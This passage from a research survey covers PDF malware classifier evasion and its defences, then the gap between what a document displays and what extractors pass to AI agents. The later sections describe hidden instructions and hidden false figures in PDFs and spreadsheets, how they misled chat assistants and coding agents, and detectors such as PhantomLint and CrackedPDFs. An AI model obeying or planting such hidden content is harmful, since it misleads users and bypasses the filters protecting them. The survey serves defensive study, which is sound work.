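Xu and colleagues also tested whether a file made to evade one classifier would evade the other. For 388 of the 500 original files, the versions that had evaded SL2013 also evaded PDFrate. The versions that had evaded PDFrate also evaded SL2013 for only two of the original files. They attribute the difference to the classifiers' features. A change to the object tree also tends to alter PDFrate's counts and positions, whereas a change to those counts may leave SL2013's structural paths almost as they were. An attacker with a copy of SL2013, the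 stricter classifier, could thus have defeated PDFrate without submitting any files to it. Hiding a classifier from the public therefore offers limited protection if a similar one is available to download.

### Evasion with only a yes or no

The automated search relied on the classifier's scores to determine whether a change had helped. Xu and colleagues therefore suggested that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible, although they doubted that this would solve the underlying problem. Most real filters do hide them. An email service, for example, accepts or rejects an attachment without reporting a score.

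Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, showed that an attacker could evade a classifier without seeing its scores. Their attacker knows nothing about the classifier's features or training data, sees only its verdicts, and changes files at random. They modified the same 500 files, and all 500 evaded both PDFrate and a classifier they called Hidost, the name Xu and colleagues had used for SL2013.

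Dang and colleagues measured progress by counting how many random changes it took to break a file's exploit and how many it took for the classifier to accept the file. The attacker wants acceptance to come first. For one typical file, the exploit broke after about 42 changes on average, while the classifier accepted the file only after about 60, so most attempts broke the exploit before the classifier accepted the file. But the counts varied a lot between attempts. The researchers repeatedly selected the altered files with the smallest gap between the two counts and continued from those, until the classifier accepted a file whose exploit still worked.

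Dang and colleagues then made the task harder by lowering the threshold score at which PDFrate labels a file malicious and allowing at most 2,500 submissions per file. They still succeeded with every file at a threshold of 0.45, but the success rate fell to 68% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35. Under the same limit, the score-based search of Xu and colleagues reached 26% at 0.35, even though it gave the attacker more information. Dang and colleagues suggest that their measure is more informative because it also reflects how close a file is to breaking, which a classifier's score does not. However, the comparison was somewhat unfavorable to Xu's method because they had turned off its ability to reuse successful changes from one file on another.

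These figures show that a stricter threshold and a limit on submissions can make evasion considerably harder. PDFrate's designers had reported similar accuracy for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, so a stricter setting might not reduce accuracy much, though Dang and colleagues thought this needed further study. They also observed that an attacker usually has to submit hundreds of similar files, which an alert operator could notice. Reverse mimicry doesn't produce this pattern, because the attacker may need to send only one file.

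### What the classifiers had in common

Attackers with very different levels of knowledge defeated these classifiers, so secrecy would have been a weak defence. Šrndić and Laskov traced the problem to the use of side effects as features, which an attacker can also study and change. They saw only two protections, finding better features or hiding enough of the existing ones. Their own experiment suggests that hiding enough is difficult, since their attack succeeded even though about a third of PDFrate's features were unknown to them. Hiding features also does nothing against reverse mimicry.

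Removing the weak features would have left little for a classifier to use. Across the 16,985 files that evaded PDFrate, the search changed 68 different features without stopping the exploit, and it changed the file size every time. Xu and colleagues concluded that probably all the features of both classifiers could be manipulated this way, and that a robust classifier would have to measure something an attacker cannot change without losing the harmful effect.

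There is some evidence that features more closely tied to harmful behavior are harder to disguise. Lux0R, a 2014 detector, records which PDF-specific functions a script uses. According to the survey by Maiorca and colleagues, its designers added the functions found in harmless documents to malicious samples, and Lux0R still detected most of them. This is weak evidence at best, because the designers were testing their own detector with a feature-space attack, the same kind of test that had made SL2013 look robust.

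### How far the laboratory results reach

In these experiments, a successful evasion is stronger evidence than a failed one. If an automated search finds a working malicious file that a classifier accepts, the classifier is not robust, but if the search fails, a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Xu and colleagues make this point about their own method. A figure such as 16% robustness is therefore an upper limit, measured with one attack and one set of resources.

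The evasion rates are harder to generalize. Two of the most important studies used the same 500 files, which exploited the same two old flaws, and opened them in the same kind of sandbox. The targets were research systems whose features, code or training data were public. Šrndić and Laskov chose PDFrate partly because of its weaknesses, and noted that better-known commercial detectors used features that were secret or much harder to control. They also noted that the classifier they attacked was never retrained. A company that updates its detector every week would give an attacker less time to practice, but it would have to decide what data to use for retraining.

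The experiments also don't show how often criminals evaded classifiers in this way. Many may not have needed to. Maiorca and Biggio mention a malicious PDF from 2010 that 22 of the 55 antivirus engines on VirusTotal still failed to detect almost seven years later, although it had not been adapted to any classifier. More recently, *The Mimic Octopus* (Gazick, 2025) describes phishing campaigns that use deliberately corrupted files to get past filters, but these exploit the way programs repair damaged documents, not the statistical patterns a classifier relies on.

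## Which defences of PDF classifiers held, and at what cost?

No defence stopped every known way of evading a PDF classifier. Several stopped particular attacks or made evasion much slower, but they usually produced more false positives. Most of them built on the idea of including disguised malicious files in the training data.

### Training on the expected attack

In 2012, PDFrate's designers proposed the simplest version, which was to disguise some of the malicious training examples as an attacker might and then train the random forest on them. Šrndić and Laskov called this "vaccination" and tested it on a copy of PDFrate in 2014.

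The vaccinated forest resisted the attack that PDFrate's designers had expected, which gives the most informative features random values typical of harmless files. Against Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attack, its accuracy fell below 10%. The expected attack chooses each value separately, which produces combinations that few real documents have, whereas mimicry copies a combination from a real document.

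When Šrndić and Laskov vaccinated the forest with mimicry examples instead, it resisted mimicry again. They concluded that vaccination works against any attack the defender correctly anticipates, but that it is unrealistic to expect such foresight.

### Leaving doubtful files undecided

Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, proposed a defence that does not depend on predicting the attack. With PDFrate's usual threshold, a file for which 49% of the trees vote "malicious" gets the same benign verdict as a file for which none do. Smutz and Stavrou instead measured how far the trees agree:

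*A* = 2|*v* − 0.5|

where *v* is the share of "malicious" votes. *A* is 1 when all the trees agree and 0 when the vote is tied. If *A* is below 0.5, which means that *v* lies between 25% and 75%, the classifier returns "uncertain" instead of a verdict. Each tree tests only some of the features, so an incomplete disguise tends to deceive some trees and not others.

They first tried this on 12,000 ordinary PDFs from VirusTotal, half of them malicious, using a version of PDFrate trained on more than 100,000 files from a university. The share of malicious files labeled benign fell from 3.57% to 1.58%, and the false positive rate fell from 0.22% to 0.08%. But the classifier marked 3.68% of all files as uncertain, and someone would have to examine these by other means. An older version trained on Contagio marked 18.9% of the files as uncertain and still labeled 14.0% of the malicious ones benign.

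Smutz and Stavrou then tested the Contagio version on disguised malicious files, 100 of each kind.

| Disguise | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, attacker knows the features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Mimicry, attacker also knows the training data and algorithm | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Reverse mimicry, added script | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Reverse mimicry, added program | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Reverse mimicry, embedded PDF | 93 | 7 | 0 |

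The method worked well against an attacker with limited knowledge and poorly against most reverse mimicry, where the malicious content is a small addition to a harmless document. The university version did better and did not label any of the files with added scripts or programs as benign, although its designers had retrained it after the reverse mimicry attack appeared, which may have helped. It still accepted 81 of the 100 files with an embedded PDF, because PDFrate can't examine the contents of the compressed stream that holds it. Smutz and Stavrou fixed this by extracting the embedded PDF and classifying it separately, after which both versions gave it a score above 97%.

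The same idea also helped a support vector machine that had been easy to evade with an optimized attack. Smutz and Stavrou replaced it with an ensemble of 100 smaller ones, each trained on a random tenth of the features. The ensemble classed at most 8 of 100 disguised files as benign, but it also classed 4.5% of undisguised files as uncertain. Training each machine on a random part of the files but all of the features offered no protection, so the defence depended on the machines using different features.

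These results overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence. For that attacker, the "uncertain" band is a stricter threshold, because a file must score below 25% instead of 50% to get through. Dang and colleagues later found that a stricter threshold slowed their search but didn't stop it. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledged that evasion was still possible with a more complete disguise.

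### Retraining on successful evasions

Vaccination relies on a guess about the attack. A defender can avoid guessing by attacking the classifier, adding the files that evade it to the training data labelled "malicious", retraining, and attacking again. This is called iterative retraining, and it ends when the attack finds no new evasions or after a fixed number of rounds.

Retraining can make a classifier flag many harmless files. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk about the automated search he developed with Xu and Qi, Evans (2017) described retraining Hidost twice. The original classifier flagged almost no harmless files in either of two test collections. After one round of retraining, it flagged 78% of the harmless files in one collection and 30% in the other, Contagio. After two rounds, it flagged 85% and 53%.

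The 85% figure, which later papers often cite, may exaggerate the problem. The collection that produced it was labeled "Genome", a term for the harmless material that the search inserts into malicious files. If its files were the source of that material, the classifier's training data had included their contents many times in files labeled malicious. Even so, a filter that flags 53% of harmless documents is useless.

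Yizheng Chen and colleagues explain why this happens in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. A successful disguise gives a malicious file nearly the same features as a harmless one. A classifier trained on enough such files, labelled as malicious, also starts to flag the harmless files they resemble. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for Android apps, where retraining raised the false positive rate to 67%.

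Tong and colleagues later retrained SL2013 and Hidost without this penalty. They ran the same automated search on 40 malicious files, added the resulting disguised files to about 10,000 training files, and repeated the process ten times for SL2013. On 100 other malicious files, SL2013's robustness to the search rose from 16% to 96%, while its performance on ordinary files was essentially unchanged. The small number of disguised files may explain why the result differed from Evans's, though no experiment compared the two setups directly.

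### Features that an attack has to keep

The search is slow because of its sandbox checks. Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether a defender could train on a feature-space attack instead of a realizable one, which alters an actual file that still works afterwards. Their simulated attacker starts from the features *x*_M of a malicious file and looks for a list *x* that minimizes

*f*(*x*) + λ*c*(*x*_M, *x*)

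where *f* is the classifier's score, with higher scores meaning "malicious", and *c* is the sum of the squared changes to the features. For SL2013 and Hidost, *c* is just the number of changed features. With λ = 0.005, the value used in most of the tests, it pays to change one more feature only if this lowers the score by more than 0.005. The program changes one feature at a time, keeps the changes that help, and repeats the process from several random starting points.

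Retraining on these simulated evasions helped SL2013 and Hidost much less than retraining on real ones. One problem is that the simulated attacker can delete anything, including the script that carries out the attack. The classifier then trains on evasions that would be harmless in practice.

Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. They deleted each object in turn from a malicious PDF and checked in a sandbox whether the file still did harm. If deletion stopped the attack, they tried replacing the object with one from a harmless file instead. If that also stopped the attack, they counted the feature as conserved for that file. They then combined the results from many files and dropped features that were conserved in only a few.

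Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features survived this process, along with 7 of Hidost's 961. Most concern scripts or actions that run when the file opens, but one is the presence of a page tree, which nearly every PDF has. So a conserved feature is not necessarily good evidence of malice. A missing author name is much better evidence in the Contagio files, but an attacker can easily add a name. Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to choose SL2013's eight most useful features. Only three were conserved, and a classifier using those eight was easy to evade.

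They added one constraint to the simulated attack:

*x*ᵢ = *x*_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature *i*

The attacker may change anything except the conserved features. This table shows how well each classifier then withstood the real automated search. It includes two copies of PDFrate that use support vector machines.

| Classifier | Untreated | Retrained on simulated attack | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on real attack |
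|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |
| PDFrate, yes/no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

The constraint removed most of the gap between simulated and real attacks for SL2013, and all of it for Hidost. Constraining only the features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might have done, worked even better for SL2013, with 100% robustness, but raised Hidost's robustness to only 53%.

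Tong and colleagues were surprised that PDFrate became fully robust to the search once it recorded only whether a file had features such as fonts and pages, not how many of each (last row). The change may have worked because 70 fonts then have no more effect than one, which limits how far an attacker can change any feature's value.

Retraining Hidost on simulated attacks without holding the conserved features fixed made it catch noticeably fewer malicious files when its threshold allowed less than 1% false positives. Holding those features fixed reduced this loss but didn't remove it. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Contagio, the classifier hardened with conserved features had about 71 times the false positive rate of their own classifier.

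### What happened when the attack changed

Retraining on the real search gave some of the highest figures in the table, but those figures measured resistance only to that search. Tong and colleagues then tried other attacks on the same classifiers.

One attack was MalGAN, in which a neural network learns which features to add to a malicious file. Most of the classifiers retrained on the real search had 0% robustness against it, while those retrained on the simulation with conserved features fixed had 100%. MalGAN doesn't produce actual PDFs, but Tong and colleagues counted it as realizable because it only adds features, and an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a file.

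Attacks that did use real files showed a similar pattern. Reverse mimicry defeated most of the classifiers retrained on the search. A stronger version of Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attack, which copied the documents that the classifier scored as most clearly harmless, usually evaded the numerical version of PDFrate retrained on the search. The copy retrained on the simulated attack remained robust.

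A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features withstood the automated search every time, but when Tong and colleagues set its false positive rate to 4%, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files. Checking only for JavaScript gave the same false positive rate and missed 14%.

These small classifiers were also less robust than they first appeared. Reverse mimicry evaded some of them by placing scripts in parts of the file that SL2013 and Hidost did not measure. Tong and colleagues then designed an attack that hid the conserved features from the PDFrate copy by exploiting a bug in its feature extraction. Robustness fell to zero for the classifier that used only those features, but the one that used all its features, and had trained with the conserved ones fixed, still caught 98% of the files.

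That last result is hard to explain if the conserved features themselves provided the protection. They seem to have helped mainly by keeping the simulated attacks realistic during training, while the finished classifier also used many other features. Tong and colleagues found the result surprising and did not determine how much the exact choice of conserved features matters.

These figures may not apply to other exploits. Most of the tests started from the same small group of old exploits that Xu and colleagues had used, and the sandbox found the conserved features of those exploits. About 14% of the malicious files in Tong and colleagues' test set didn't use JavaScript, so different features might be essential to them.

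### Guarantees for a limited set of changes

All the defences described so far rely on attacks that someone has tried. Chen and colleagues wanted to prove that no attack of a certain kind could succeed. They trained neural networks on the type of features Hidost uses and defined the permitted attacks in terms of the main branches of a PDF's object tree. Their data had 42 such branches.

One of their robustness properties requires the classifier to still label a malicious PDF as malicious after an attacker adds any content within a single main branch of the file. For instance, inserting any number of pages from a harmless document changes only the branch that holds the pages. That branch has 1,195 features, each either 0 or 1, so there are up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ possible results, too many to test individually.

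Interval analysis bounds the lowest score an attacker can reach without testing every possible change. Suppose that a simple classifier gives a file the score 2 − 0.5*a* − 0.3*b*, that a positive score means "malicious", and that the attacker can set *a* and *b* anywhere from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the file is always classified as malicious. For a neural network, the program carries such ranges through each layer to get a cautious bound on the worst case. If the file is still classified as malicious at that bound, the guarantee holds for every permitted change, including those made by new attacks. If not, an evasion may or may not exist.

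During training, the program minimizes the sum of two errors:

*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + max *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*′))

where *y* is the correct label, *L* is the error on a file, and the maximum covers every permitted altered version *x*′. The program uses the cautious bound in place of the exact maximum. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary files, and the second penalizes it for the worst disguise.

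Chen and colleagues calculated the share of 3,416 malicious test files for which each guarantee held.

| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Retrained on disguised examples | Trained for two guarantees | Trained for three guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete content in one branch | 90.25% | 98.51% | 99.68% | 99.03% |
| Add content in one branch | 0% | 0% | 91.86% | 99.00% |
| Delete content in two branches | 49.82% | 87.47% | 85.28% | 58.58% |
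| Add content in all 42 branches | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.99% |
| False positive rate | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.56% | 1.89% |

The main model, trained for two guarantees, averaged 92.27% over the first three kinds of change, with 99.74% accuracy on ordinary files. A proof of robustness is worth more than a test against one attack. When the network retrained on disguised examples was tested, an attack limited to adding content in one branch failed on 84.6% of the files, but the analysis could not rule out a successful attack on even one of them.

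The main model's false positive rate of 0.56% is eight times that of the ordinary network, though far below Evans's 85%. If 100 of 100,000 incoming documents were malicious, the main model would flag about 560 harmless ones and the ordinary network about 70. The model trained for three guarantees would flag nearly 1,900. It also did worst on newer files in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

### Attackers outside the guarantee

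A real attacker doesn't have to stay within one branch. Chen and colleagues tested their main model against an improved version of the automated search, which could change any part of the file. The search eventually evaded the model with all 495 malicious PDFs that they could test in their sandbox. But it had to change as many as 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network, and needed up to 21 times as many insertions, deletions and replacements. The search took between three days and two weeks to evade each model it defeated.

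The researchers also designed attacks specifically for the hardened models. Their best attack on the model trained for three guarantees still failed on 44% of the files after three weeks, when the search stopped making progress. That is encouraging, although a better search might have gotten more files past the model.

The guarantees do not cover reverse mimicry, a simple attack that starts from a harmless file, because they apply only to changes made to a malicious one. The main model and the ordinary network both caught none of the 250 working files that Chen and colleagues produced this way, while the model trained for three guarantees caught 50.8%.

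Chen and colleagues compared their models with monotonic classifiers, whose scores can never fall when someone adds content, so additions alone cannot hide a file they would otherwise catch. The monotonic classifier caught about 99% of the malicious files however much content the attacker added, but it was guaranteed to catch less than 9% of them when the attacker deleted content in one branch. Its false positive rate was nearly 2%. An attacker could evade a monotonic classifier with ten or fewer feature changes by moving the exploit to another part of the file and deleting other content.

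### Have newer methods done better?

Work on these defences has continued, mostly for detectors of malicious programs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses monotonicity to obtain robustness guarantees. Making a detector more robust can still make it less accurate, however. The paper notes that randomized smoothing, a rival method that classifies many randomly altered versions of an input, significantly lowers accuracy on Windows malware.

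Liu and colleagues argue that earlier defences improved the training but kept the weak features of PDFrate and Hidost. Their own features clearly outperformed both hardened classifiers, at least on the old files, but they did not test these features against an automated search that adapts working files to the classifier.

Deployed systems have similar weaknesses. Evans reported in 2017 that simple changes got 179 of 380 malicious PDFs past Gmail's scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that Gmail's malware detection still depended in part on a single neural network that an attacker could mislead by changing a few bytes of a file. Relatively simple defences raised that network's robustness by 75%, even against an attacker who could train similar networks with the same method.

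The problem Šrndić and Laskov found with vaccination also persists. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), researchers trained detectors against either a feature-space attack or MalGuise, which searches for a series of changes to a program that will evade detection. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from the feature-space attack, and training against the feature-space attack did not consistently help against MalGuise. They concluded that robustness belongs to "the model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone.

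### What a defence needed in order to generalize

Training on a wide range of evasions was more useful than training on many versions of one. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns a general strategy and tries varied approaches while learning. Detectors trained on the evasions it collected also resisted an attacker they had never encountered, and did so better than detectors trained on evasions optimized one file at a time. Training on evasions from either *REPLICANT* or the attack it was compared with lowered the detectors' average F1, a score that combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct, by 3.1 to 5.6 points in the first month of testing.

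*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also found that adding correctly labelled evasive programs to the training data reduced evasion in two collections. Many of those programs could evade only weaker classifiers, so this is modest evidence of how well the defence would work against a determined attacker.

Tong and colleagues' simulation probably generalized for the same reason. It could change almost any combination of features, whereas the real search tended to repeat whatever had worked before. But for SL2013 and Hidost, varied simulated evasions were not enough until the researchers also ruled out changes that would have destroyed the attack. When Chen and colleagues turned simulated evasions of their neural networks back into PDFs, more than 94% of the attempts failed on average, either because the classifier caught the resulting file or because the file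 no longer did any harm.

A defence also had to cover attacks that started from a harmless file. Methods that anticipated every addition to a malicious file could still miss malicious content added to a harmless one, and no amount of training would help a classifier detect an embedded PDF that it never unpacked.

Finally, the defender needed a way to tell whether an altered file was still malicious. For PDF exploits, a sandbox with a vulnerable reader could check this automatically, though slowly and imperfectly. Tong and colleagues relied on such a sandbox to find the conserved features, and without it they could not have told a successful evasion from a broken file.

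## Can a filter tell when an agent reads text that a person cannot see?

Some malicious PDFs got past detectors without imitating harmless files, because the detector and the PDF reader interpreted the same file differently. An agent adds more programs that interpret the file. One PDF can give different content to the person looking at the page, the program that extracts its text, a program that recognizes words in an image of the page, and the filter that checks the file. Such a difference is called a representation gap.

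Liu and Ming define two properties that a user needs from extracted text, soundness and completeness. An extractor's output is sound if it contains no important claim that is missing from what a person can see in the document or contradicts it. The output is complete if it omits nothing visible that would change the result of the user's task. A hidden instruction makes the output unsound, and so does a hidden false figure, even if it contains no instruction.

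### Disagreements between detectors and readers

Jana and Shmatikov's 2012 paper *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* described a "semantic gap" between how a malware detector processes a file and how the recipient's computer does. They found 45 ways to exploit it, and all 36 antivirus scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of them. Some files made a scanner mistake one file type for another. Others made it misread the structure of a type it had identified correctly. The malicious code was unchanged and already in the scanners' databases. They did not test PDFs.

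Jana and Shmatikov doubted that better parsers would solve the problem, because file formats leave many details open and applications differ in how they accept malformed files. A scanner would have to reproduce the behavior and bugs of every program that might open the file. Newer systems can still confuse file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attack on the Gmail neural network that identifies a file's type and sends the file to the matching detector. The attack made the network send common types, including PDFs, to the wrong detector.

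In *Extract Me If You Can* (2016), Carmony, Zhang and colleagues measured how often four open-source tools missed scripts that Adobe Reader ran when opening a PDF. They modified Reader to record these scripts and compared the records with the tools' output on 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal. On average, a tool found no script in 22% of the malicious files in which Reader had run one. Three of the tools failed on about 30% of these files, and the fourth on fewer than 1%.

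They then gave the script classifier PJScan the scripts from the modified Reader instead of those its own parser found. Its detection rate rose from 68% to 96%, so the parser had caused much of its weakness. But Adobe Reader's own interpretation also varied by version. Version 11 ran scripts in 328 files where version 9.5 ran none, and the reverse happened in 21 files, largely because each version supported features the other lacked.

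### PDF Mirage

*PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) showed that people and online services could read entirely different text in the same PDF. A PDF stores its characters separately from the shapes that a font draws for them, so a page can display one text while an extractor returns another. The researchers used this mismatch to attack three kinds of online service that extracted text without checking what the page looked like.

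One target was the software that academic conferences use to match submitted papers with reviewers. Markwood and colleagues rebuilt the INFOCOM conference's system, using 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their papers, and showed that an author could steer a submission to a chosen reviewer without visibly changing it. Another target was Turnitin, which checks for plagiarism. Copied text looked normal to a person but received a low similarity score. The researchers aimed for a score of 5% to 15%, because even honest papers share some phrases with other work and a score of zero would look odd.

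The third target was search engines. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed all five test documents under text that did not appear on the page, but the attack failed on Google. A later journal article, *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (Xiong, 2025), lists Google among the affected search engines.

Recognizing every character on every page would have exposed the mismatch, but the services avoided this because of the computing time. Markwood and colleagues proposed recognizing each character used in each font only once per document, which meant 100 to 2,000 characters instead of 50,000 to 75,000. Their check also had to allow for letters that look alike, to avoid false alarms. It was designed for mismatched fonts, though, and there are many other ways to hide text.

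### The same gap in AI services

The gap between what a PDF displays and what software extracts from it carries over to agents more directly than feature mimicry does. Feature mimicry exploited classifiers that relied on the habits of malware authors. The representation gap depends on the PDF format and text-extraction software, and AI services use the same format and similar software. Nine years after PDF Mirage, Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested mismatched fonts on six AI platforms. Most of the systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that recognized the words on the rendered page were robust.

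Liu and Ming tested 25 different gaps on 16 PDF tools and seven commercial AI services. Every gap affected at least one tool, and each service was exposed to 12 to 21 of them. Exposure depended mainly on the conversion software, so the same model could receive different text from the same PDF through a company's website than through its API. In one web service, hidden content reached the model from longer PDFs but not from short ones, perhaps because the service switched to text extraction for longer files. A developer who tested that service with only a one-page file would have missed the problem.

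Office documents have similar gaps. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten text extractors and found 19 places in the file formats where at least one extractor returned content that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one dropped visible content. Extractors can also return a different value from the one a person sees. In Li's example, a spreadsheet stores a budget total of 1,000,000 but uses a common number format that displays amounts in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Widely used extractors ignore the format and return the stored number, so a manager could approve a budget of $1,000 while the agent worked with 1,000,000.

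Li tried five such attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents. Each of the eight was misled by at least one attack, and the number format alone misled seven of them in at least nine out of ten trials. None of the files contained an instruction, so a filter for planted instructions would have had nothing to detect.

Agent developers have an advantage over makers of antivirus software because they often choose the extractor, and can make sure that the filter and the model receive exactly the same text. A scanner on a company's mail server cannot determine which program will open an attachment. But even when the filter and the model receive the same text, it may still differ from what the user sees. Matching the two is also hard to guarantee for coding agents, which, as Li notes, write their own scripts to open documents and may choose a different extraction library each time.

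### What a filter loses when it receives only text

An attacker can hide text by making it invisible, tiny or nearly the same color as the background, by placing it outside the visible page, or by covering it. They can also make the stored characters differ from the displayed ones. Extraction turns all of this into ordinary text, so a filter that receives only the extracted text can judge the wording but can't tell whether someone hid it.

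Whether the text is hidden matters because many documents contain visible instructions for a language model. Murray (2025) notes that the *PhantomLint* paper is itself an example, since it quotes many planted instructions and hides none. A filter that checked only the wording would probably flag it.

Harmless PDFs can also contain hidden text. Scanning software often adds recognized text to a page image so that people can search the document, and Leanpub's *How can I make the invisible OCR information on a scanned PDF* explains that this text is invisible by design. The displayed and stored text can also differ by accident. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF that displayed "COVID" correctly but stored it as "COvID", one of about 175 such errors in the file. A filter that treated every invisible word or mismatched letter as a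 sign of attack would wrongly flag both kinds of document.

### Comparing visible text with extracted text

Murray's program, PhantomLint, therefore looks for text that resembles an instruction and that a person cannot see. It compares each block of extracted text with ten phrases typical of planted instructions, such as a request for a positive review. A small language model compares their meanings, so the wording need not match exactly.

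If part of a block resembles one of the phrases, PhantomLint draws the area of the page that the block occupies and runs character recognition on the image. It then computes

Δ = *E* \ *O*

where *E* is the set of words in the extracted block, *O* is the set of words recognized in the image, and Δ contains the words that are in *E* but not in *O*. PhantomLint reports a hidden instruction if Δ overlaps with the suspicious passage. The area has to be as small as possible, because a visible copy of the same words elsewhere in the image would make the hidden ones appear visible. This method doesn't depend on how someone hid the text.

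Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents: 26 synthetic files covering nine ways of hiding text, 119 real documents that contained instructions for a language model, and all 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. PhantomLint detected the hidden instructions in all 26 synthetic files and in all 113 real documents that had them, mostly CVs and preprints. It flagged none of the six real documents with visible instructions.

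Among the conference papers, PhantomLint raised three alarms, all of them false, which Murray reports as a false positive rate of about 0.092% (3/3,257). In each case, character recognition had failed near words that resembled the listed phrases, for example because of a very small font. With only three events, the rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.27%. Even the upper end would mean about 270 false alarms per 100,000 harmless documents, although conference papers may be easier to check than invoices or scanned forms.

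The perfect detection rate is less convincing because Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases known from earlier cases, and some of these phrases are also on PhantomLint's list. The test shows that PhantomLint can recognize hidden text when the wording is familiar, but it does not measure how often PhantomLint would miss an unfamiliar instruction. The conference papers do not answer this either, because PhantomLint found no hidden instructions in them, although ICML's organizers had reported some in accepted papers. The authors may have removed the instructions from the final versions, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

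PhantomLint's first step selects only text that resembles an instruction, so it would never compare a hidden sentence that gives a false price with the page. The program also can check only text that its own extractor finds. Murray added a step to recover some hidden text that common PDF tools skip after discovering that ChatGPT could read it. Carmony and colleagues found the same problem in malware detectors, which missed content that Adobe Reader could read.

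The comparison is slow, averaging 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. Li's defence for Office files, Prism, takes about half a millisecond per document because it usually does not draw the page. It uses the file's formatting rules to determine which text is visible and how numbers appear, and gives the model only that version. When the rules are not enough to determine this, Prism draws the document with several programs and compares the results. Prism does not need to classify hidden text as malicious or harmless, since the model never receives it. Giving the model the numbers as they appear also protects against false figures, which PhantomLint would ignore.

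Liu and Ming wrote a static scanner that checks a PDF for the structures behind their 25 gaps. It flagged all 25 in their test, but they had designed its rules around those gaps. The existing safety filters they tested covered only some kinds of hidden text. Filters for hidden text cannot help when every word is visible but the extractor returns the words in a different order or decodes them as different characters.

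### CrackedPDFs: a test with matched files

CrackedPDFs, which Thienpreecha and Subramanian published in July 2026, tests whether a trained detector can combine evidence from a file's structure and its text. The collection contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents, such as memos, invoices and worksheets. In 9,774 of the files, a program added an instruction that a text extractor could find but a person could not see. The other 19,548 are harmless.

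Half of the harmless files are clean originals, and half are matched variants, which come from the same base documents as the files with instructions. Without the variants, a detector could succeed by recognizing by-products of the way Thienpreecha and Subramanian made the attack files. They also kept all versions of a base document together when they divided the collection, so that no detector was tested on a document used to train it. They used 23,766 files for training, 2,637 for validation and 2,919 for the final test. The test set had 973 files of each type (files with instructions, clean originals and matched variants).

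They compared detectors by F1, where precision is the share of warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flagged every file in this test would have a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

| Detector | F1 on the test files |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression, structure only | 0.502 |
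| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost (decision trees), structure only | 0.651 |
| Combined detector, structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model, extracted text | 1.000 |

PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta meant to recognize prompt injections, caught only about 245 of the 973 files with hidden instructions (a recall of 0.252). Its F1 score implies that roughly 86% of its warnings were correct. Unlike PromptGuard, the learned detectors in the table were trained on this collection, so the comparison favors them.

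The two models that used only structure did little better than flagging every file, and logistic regression was practically no better. Their features included counts of text in unusual positions and text with unusual display settings, but these were not enough to separate attack files from harmless ones when the harmless files included matched variants.

The word-frequency model's perfect score was misleading. Thienpreecha and Subramanian had wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker to check their files, and they found that such markers and other artificial phrases were among the words the model relied on most. An attacker would have no reason to include them. PDFrate's reliance on missing fonts was a similar flaw, but real malware often did lack fonts, while the marker existed only in the test collection.

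The combined detector used structural features of the document along with its text, from which the researchers had removed the markers. It reached a recall of 99.8%. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its F1 fell to 0.500, so the high recall did not come from an accidental pattern in how they had divided the files. They do not report how a model would perform on the cleaned text alone, so it is unclear how much the structural features contributed, or whether the generated instructions had other telltale wording that the cleaning left in place.

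### Where the false alarms fell

At least 77 of the combined detector's 78 false alarms in the whole test were on the matched variants. This can be worked out from the published figures. On the 973 attack files and 973 matched variants, the detector was right 95.9% of the time, which means it made 79 or 80 errors. Two of those were missed attacks, so the other 77 or 78 were false alarms on the variants.

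So the detector flagged about 8% of the matched variants and almost none of the clean originals. The overall rate of 4.0% averages these two rates and would change with the mix of harmless files. If 100 of 100,000 incoming documents were attacks and all the harmless ones resembled the variants, the detector would raise about 8,000 false alarms, and only one warning in 81 would be correct. There would be few false alarms if the harmless documents all resembled the clean originals. The test doesn't establish which case is closer to the mix of documents a real office receives.

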